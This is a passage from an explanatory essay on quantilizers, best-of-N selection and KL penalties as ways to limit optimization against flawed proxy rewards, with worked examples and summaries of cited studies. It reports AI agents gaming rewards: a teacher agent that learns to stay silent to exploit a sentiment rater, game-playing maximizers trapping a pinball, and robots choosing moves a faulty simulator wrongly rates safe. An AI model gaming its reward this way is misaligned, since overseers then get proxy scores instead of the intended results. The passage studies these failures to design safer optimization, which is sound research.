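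Randomizing protects the district only if it uses the right proportions. Suppose it picks eight hours with probability x and three hours otherwise. Its average proxy score is 70 + 20x. The average hidden cost is at most 50x if it all falls on the eight-hour plans, or about 5.6 × (1 − x) if it all falls on the three-hour plans. These limits are equal when x is 0.1, which guarantees the district 67, compared with 65.7 when x is 0.05 and 64 when x is 0.2.

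Expected utility likewise gave the driver who had to avoid a landmine no reason to randomize, but randomizing was the only way to keep the risk down. The quantilizer's guarantee is of no use to a Bayesian who fully trusts the capped model, but it is valuable to someone who knows k and doubts everything more specific, including that model.

### Best-of-N as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, which is useful because developers already use it widely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that an answer wins. Suppose no two answers have the same score. Let F be the probability that a random draw scores no higher than a given answer, and let G be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The answer wins if all N draws score no higher than it does, but not all of them score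 strictly lower. This has probability

F^N − G^N = (F − G) × (F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)G + … + G^(N−1)).

The first factor, F − G, is the answer's base probability. The second is a sum of N terms, each at most 1, so best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as its base probability. By the same argument as for the quantilizer, if the hidden cost is never negative and averages at most k under the base distribution, the expected cost of the chosen answer is at most Nk.

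Gui and colleagues' limit on the effect of a hidden defect is closely related to the bound Nk. If a defect affects a thousandth of the base distribution and reduces the value by at most its full range, k is a thousandth of the range. For best-of-10, Nk is 1% of the range, nearly the same as their limit. At N = 1,000, Nk is the whole range, while their limit is 63% of it, so Nk can be too loose when N is large.

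The bound doesn't depend on how the candidates are ranked, since an answer can't win unless at least one of the N draws produces it. It therefore also holds when best-of-N subtracts a novelty penalty or uses an ensemble's average score. Even if the penalty or the ensemble works badly, the original proxy's expected error on the selected answer is at most Nk.

A quantilizer achieves a higher average proxy score than taking the best of several draws with the same cap. If the district draws ten plans from its base distribution and keeps the top scorer, it picks eight hours 9.6% of the time, three hours 56% and two hours 32%. The average corrected written mark is then 70.4 and the average oral mark is 65.6, compared with 72 and 67 for the 10% quantilizer. For normally distributed scores, the best of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 10% averages 1.75.

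An agent can recover most of that difference by drawing more candidates without choosing from a smaller fraction of them. Suppose it draws 100 and picks one of the ten highest-scoring at random. An answer with base probability p appears 100p times on average, and each copy has at most a one in ten chance of being picked. The density ratio is therefore at most 10, as it is for a 10% quantilizer, and the average score is close to the quantilizer's.

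*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a naive way to build a quantilizer, which is to sample several answers from a generative model and keep the best. The post gives two reasons to doubt that this makes such models much more useful for alignment. A smaller q makes the model more capable but weakens the guarantee proportionally, and the method takes a lot of computation for what it achieves. Selecting from the top thousandth, for example, takes about a thousand samples per answer.

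Training a model on the proxy can move it much further. Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the loss from training on a corrected judge, compared with training on the true reward, by

(β/2) × (largest density ratio) × (variance of the corrected judge's error).

The designers measure the variance on the distribution from which they draw outputs for labelling. The density ratio compares the models that training might produce with that distribution, so it depends on the unknown true reward. With a quantilizer or best-of-N, the designers choose the cap on this ratio themselves. In the earlier example where training raised the share of bad outputs from 1% to more than 99%, best-of-10 would pick a bad output less than 10% of the time.

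If designers know the average squared error instead of the average error, they can sometimes get a much better bound. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that the loss from errors in the reward model grows at most in proportion to

√(N × average squared error).

Suppose a reward model overrates every answer by exactly 0.1 and N is 100. The bound Nk is 10, while the square-root bound is 1. For a rare, large error like the district's, Nk is the smaller bound. The average squared error there is 25, so at N = 10 the square-root bound is 15.8, while Nk is 5.

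Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can do nearly as badly as their bound allows. Their alternative sets the strength of selection separately from the number of samples. It never picks an answer that scores below a threshold, and it multiplies the base probability of any other answer by an amount proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer above its threshold by the same factor, 1/q.

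The method's guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows, provided the strength of selection is fixed. But designers would need to know the average squared error and how well the base distribution covers good answers to choose the best strength.

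## What the quantilizer's guarantee still assumes

The limit k on the average hidden cost of ordinary actions is a claim about the proxy's error, so, like an error model, it needs support from data or outside knowledge.

### Estimating k

Designers can estimate k by drawing actions from the base distribution, measuring their true values and averaging the hidden costs. This requires no extrapolation to unfamiliar actions. But a rare disaster can account for most of the true average, and a sample can easily miss it.

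Suppose designers check 30,000 ordinary actions and find no disasters. If the disaster rate were 1 in 10,000, they would have only a 5% chance of finding none, so they can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. A 1% quantilizer can make any action up to 100 times more likely, so its own disaster rate could be as high as 1 in 100. To lower that limit to one in a million, the designers would have to check about 300 million ordinary actions without finding a disaster.

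Bounding k requires a limit on how much an action can be overrated, as well as on how often overrating occurs. An action that makes up a billionth of the base distribution and is overrated by a billion points adds 1 point to k, and 30,000 samples have only a 0.003% chance of including it. The school district knows that no plan can be overrated by more than 100 points. That bound was too loose to help it choose a plan directly, but it is useful here. If the district checked 300 plans and found none overrated, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of plans are, so k would be below 1 point. A 30% quantilizer would then guarantee an average oral mark of 64.7, compared with 61.2 for imitating the base distribution.

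Designers who have already chosen a proxy and a value of q can skip most of the measurements. About 300 of the 30,000 sampled actions fall in the top 1%, and a 1% quantilizer picks only from those. If the designers check 300 top-ranked actions and find no disasters, they get the same limit of 1 in 100. But this limit holds only for that proxy and q, while k applies to any proxy with the same hidden costs. The checks may also require someone to carry out the high-scoring actions, which is unsafe if one could do permanent damage.

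For ordinary actions, existing records may be enough. If people have made a certain kind of trade three billion times without causing a market crash, the rate of crashes per trade is probably below one in a billion. But this works only if someone would have noticed the harm and traced it to the trade.

### Hidden gains that offset hidden losses

The proof of the k/q bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative. Carey examines the case where some actions are better than their proxy scores and k limits only the average signed error, so underrated actions offset overrated ones.

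Suppose that the three-hour and eight-hour plans in the district's table are worthless, with an oral mark of 0, and that the zero-hour plans deserve 76 instead of 58. The overrated plans add 0.09 × 70 + 0.01 × 90 = 7.2 points to the average error, and the underrated plans subtract 0.4 × 18 = 7.2. The average signed error is therefore zero, but a 10% quantilizer picks only worthless plans. Imitating the base distribution still gives an average oral mark of 62.2.

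The same construction works against any rule except imitation, because any other rule takes some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. An adversary can put a cost on the first action and an offsetting gain on the second, which lowers the rule's average without changing the base average. If costs and gains have no limits, the adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large. Carey's theorems show which rule gives the best guarantee in each case.

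| Largest hidden cost of an action | Largest hidden gain of an action | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | c | Quantilizer |
| c | Unlimited | Maximizer or imitation |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Imitation |

When the largest hidden gain is c, a quantilizer's average proxy error is at most

k/q + c × (1 − q)/q.

The second term accounts for hidden gains outside the top fraction, which allow extra costs inside it. With k at 0.5 and c at 1 point, the district's 10% quantilizer could lose 14 points instead of 5, so it guarantees only 58. A 30% quantilizer now has the best guarantee, 64. If hidden gains can exceed 3.7 points, no quantilizer guarantees more than imitation, which guarantees 61.7.

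If a proxy overrates no plan by more than c, a maximizer is guaranteed a true score of at least its proxy score minus c, however much the proxy underrates some plans. If c were 15 points, the district would do best to pick eight hours every time, which would guarantee a true score of at least 75.

Taylor's version of the assumption avoids the problem because it limits the average absolute error. Underrated plans then count toward the limit instead of offsetting overrated ones, and the k/q bound holds again. In the example with worthless plans, the average absolute error is 14.4 points, so the bound for a 10% quantilizer is 144 points. That bound doesn't help the district choose a plan, but it doesn't give the district false confidence either.

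Noisy measurements inflate the average absolute error. Suppose each oral mark is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. This noise averages out of the signed error, but it adds about 1.2 points to the district's estimate of k even if the district counts only overrated plans. For a 10% quantilizer, this adds 12 points to the bound.

For an agent that acts in the wider world, the average absolute error may be enormous even for ordinary actions, since any of them could have large, remote consequences, good or bad. MIRI describes a variant in which designers require the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a domain they specify. A k for that domain would be easier to estimate, but it would not protect against harm elsewhere.

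### Many choices in a row

The cap on the density ratio applies to a single choice. If an agent uses a 10% quantilizer for each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution. Suppose a disaster requires ten specific steps, each of which people take 10% of the time. People would cause it by chance once in ten billion attempts, but the agent would cause it every time if those steps have the highest proxy scores. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

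Designers can instead quantilize whole policies, which specify what the agent does at every step given what it observes. A 10% quantilizer over ten-step policies keeps the ratio at 10 for the entire sequence, so the disaster happens at most once in a billion attempts. Quantilizing each step separately can achieve the same overall limit, but each step would have to sample from the top 79% (0.79^10 is about 0.1).

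Choosing among whole policies raises the score more for the same allowance. If the ten steps have independent, standard normal scores that add up, sampling from the top 79% of actions at each step gives an average total of 3.6, while sampling from the top 10% of whole policies gives 5.5. But the improvement per step shrinks as the task gets longer. Over 1,000 steps, the top 10% of policies scores on average only 0.055 standard deviations per step above the mean.

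Vanessa Kosoy, two of whose 2018 posts appear in LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a list of work on the topic, found a better trade-off for cases where hidden costs have more structure. She assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that each state has its own hidden cost, however the agent got there. The agent's average cost then depends only on how much time it spends in each state. If the average cost under the reference policy is at most k, the agent is guaranteed at least

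average proxy reward − k × (largest ratio of time spent in a state),

where the ratio compares the agent's share of time in a state with the reference policy's. Kosoy's agent picks the policy that maximizes this quantity.

Suppose human drivers spend 1% of their time on back roads and a delivery robot spends 5%. The largest ratio between the robot's frequency on any type of road and the humans' is 5, so the robot's average hidden cost is at most 5k, whether it drives for an hour or a year. But if the robot chooses a road independently at each of 1,000 steps, a typical sequence of its choices is about 10^18 times as likely for the robot as for the human drivers. A limit on the ratio for whole sequences would therefore forbid behaviour that is fairly safe according to the bound on average cost.

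Kosoy also proved that an agent can compute such a policy in polynomial time, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. If the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, it needs to consider only the current state when choosing an action, though it may have to choose randomly.

The assumption about states can easily fail. One small withdrawal from a charity's account may be harmless, but a hundred in a row may empty it. The designers would have to include the balance in the state, and they might not think to if they didn't foresee the danger. The agent also has to know how the environment works, including how often the reference policy reaches each state.

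### Why a KL penalty is weaker than a cap

Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, and several of the ensemble experiments used this penalty. If p is the original distribution and Q the new one, the KL divergence is the average of ln(Q(a)/p(a)) over actions drawn from Q, measured in nats. A KL penalty limits only this average, whereas a quantilizer caps the ratio Q(a)/p(a) for every action.

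That average can hide a huge increase in a rare event. Suppose an agent keeps its original behaviour 99% of the time and otherwise takes an action whose base probability is 10^−12. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/10^−12) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.22 nats.

The action is now 10^10 times as likely, and so is any harm it does. A 10% quantilizer never makes anything more than ten times as likely, but its divergence can be as high as 2.3 nats. The KL penalty could therefore be ten times as large for the quantilizer as for the far more dangerous agent.

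An agent will make such a move only if it raises the proxy score by more than the penalty. That depends on the tail of the proxy scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the scores are heavy-tailed under the original distribution, an agent can reach any average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. This holds, for example, if ordinary actions score above x with probability 1/x².

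| Score to exceed | Base probability | Raised to | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 10^−12 | 10^−4 | At least 100 | 0.0017 nats |
| One billion | 10^−18 | 10^−6 | At least 1,000 | 0.00003 nats |

The second agent gains more and incurs a smaller penalty, because a higher score makes up for a lower probability. If the extreme scores come from proxy error rather than true value, the true value the agent achieves stays near that of the original model while its proxy score grows without limit. In this example, a 10% quantilizer's average score is only 6.3.

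When the scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score. The two reward models that *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested appeared to be light-tailed. A search for high-scoring inputs to one of them found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would raise an agent's average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. The heavy-tailed failure is thus a risk for other rewards, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that a bounded reward would prevent it.

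### A base distribution learned from people

Both the cap and the KL penalty are defined relative to the base distribution, which designers rarely know exactly. They have records of what people did, so they train a model to imitate that behavior. A quantilizer built on the model can multiply the model's probabilities by 1/q, but the human probabilities may be much smaller than the model's.

Suppose people never take a certain action and the model gives it a probability of 0.1%. The KL divergence of the model from human behaviour is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure of prediction. Yet a quantilizer with q = 0.1% could take that action every time. Training penalizes a model heavily for giving too little probability to things people do, but hardly at all for giving a little to things they never do.

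*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an ideal imitator has this weakness in new situations. The imitator is a Bayesian that considers every computable theory of how people behave and gives a theory whose program is L bits long a prior weight of 2^−L. The argument has four steps.

1. Take any theory of human behaviour, and pick a simple event that has never happened in the data.
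2. Write a second theory that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts that people will maximize the agent's reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits D, which covers a description of the reward and the event, plus some fixed code. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−D times that of the first.
4. The two theories made the same predictions for all the data, so the data can't change this ratio.

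After the event, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−D, even if no human would ever behave that way. An agent can switch to that behaviour while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator to at most about 0.69 × D nats. A quantilizer over whole policies has the same problem. If D were 20, a quantilizer with q set to one millionth could maximize the reward every time.

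More human data helps very little. It can raise D by making the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The four steps of the original argument apply here to a model of people instead of a model of proxy error. The designers fit the imitator to the data they have, and the agent exploits the imitator's probabilities in situations the data doesn't cover.

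Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model agent to look for a similar weakness in practice. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the base distribution for the teacher. The researchers limited the teacher's total KL divergence from that base distribution to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

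With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, because once the silence had begun, Mixtral assigned a high probability to its continuing. With 10 nats, the teacher moved partway toward the same behaviour. In comparisons of the transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

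A total divergence limit of 10 nats lets an agent settle on a pattern that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers repeat such silences less often than that, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model of it. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit, so a low divergence per word is no reassurance. The experiment shows an agent amplifying a simple behaviour that its base model does not rule out. The theory also requires that the best policies for a reward are usually simple, which the experiment doesn't test.

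They propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory gives it. The imitator decides which theories are plausible by the same rule that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use when estimating the risk of harm. If the true theory of the human demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. Dividing the imitator's probabilities by q would therefore restore the cap relative to human behaviour.

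These lowest probabilities can add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a human for help, which it does less often over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator, though an ensemble of imitators might approximate it. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers the relevant theories. As with reward models, a mistake that every member shares would go unnoticed.

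### A maximizer with a few bits of output

In a 2021 post listed on LessWrong, the user itaibn0 argues that a quantilizer is about as capable as a maximizer that can output only log2(1/q) bits. This is 3.3 bits for a 10% quantilizer and 20 bits when q is a millionth. Since MIRI's researchers don't consider limits on an AI's output a satisfactory safety measure, itaibn0 concludes that quantilizers aren't satisfactory either.

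If the base distribution gives every strategy that takes n bits to describe a probability of at least 2^−n, ignoring constants, then a quantilizer with q = 2^−n scores at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. This is because the top q fraction contains only that strategy and others that score at least as well. Conversely, in a numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, at least one of the first few times 2^n draws will almost certainly be in the top fraction, and a maximizer can identify it by its number using about n bits.

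This comparison is fair for proxy scores but leaves out hidden costs. A maximizer that uses its bits to choose among 1/q draws from human behaviour is doing best-of-N with N = 1/q, so its average hidden cost is also at most k/q. If it uses the same number of bits to write a computer program, what designers know about people gives no such bound. A 25% quantilizer based on people steering a robot by joystick roughly imitates those people, with 2 bits of choice. A quantilizer based on random programs can find a short, dangerous program, and nobody has reason to think that k is small for random programs.

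The objection is therefore strongest when the base distribution favours simple strategies regardless of what people do. Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator comes close to doing this in new situations. The safety of the agent's selection depends on the base distribution, and the number of bits describes only how hard the agent selects from it.

### Experiments with games and robots

Carey's 2019 experiments are now mainly of historical interest. He built quantilizers by training small neural networks to imitate the recorded human games with the highest proxy scores. He compared them with networks that imitated all the games and with agents trained to maximize the proxy.

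- In Mountain Car, the aim was to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot had to travel forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The maximizer leaned over and fell.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, and the designer didn't want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped it there.

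The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximizer in all three games. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer also clearly beat imitation, but quantilizers with a larger q were not much better than imitation. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied only in pinball, the one game where hidden gains were impossible. Carey points out that the networks only approximated a quantilizer and learned from a limited sample of games. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games, for example, is about four games.

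In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of mild selection on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a trained model proposes N short movements, and a simulator predicts each result and scores it for safety and progress. They added errors to the simulator's predictions, then rescaled the scores and compared ordinary best-of-N with a softer version, in which a larger β favours high scores more strongly.

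Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely and violated a safety constraint in 10.3% of episodes. With 75 candidates and an accurate simulator, best-of-N raised safe completions to 49.8% and cut violations to 4.5%. The table gives both rates for inaccurate simulators, with 600 episodes per result.

| Simulator error | Best of 75 | Soft selection from 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% (β = 2) |
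| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% (β = 16) |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% (β = 8) |

Soft selection did better in every row, but the evidence is modest. If the episodes are independent, a gain of 4 points in safe completion is about one and a half standard errors. Choosing the best of four values of β after seeing the results also exaggerates the gains (the winner's curse). No single β was best on both measures for every error, and β = 0.5 lost most of the benefit of selection.

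Even with these errors, ordinary best-of-N beat no selection on average, but it did worst on particular groups of tasks. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion on one group of tasks near people fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75 candidates, though Khattar and colleagues picked out this group after seeing the results.

Khattar and colleagues also examined a rule that discards every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe. On saved decisions with noisy object positions, the number of unsafe movements the rule selected rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The larger search found more movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. They also tried reweighting the safety and progress scores to suit each kind of error. On tasks left out of the fitting, reweighting helped slightly when the arm responded too strongly but made results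 worse when it responded too weakly.

Both selection rules make any proposed movement at most 75 times as likely as the original model does. But an episode can contain 40 decisions, and the factors can multiply to 75^40, or about 10^75, so the cap on each decision doesn't usefully limit what the robot does over a whole episode.
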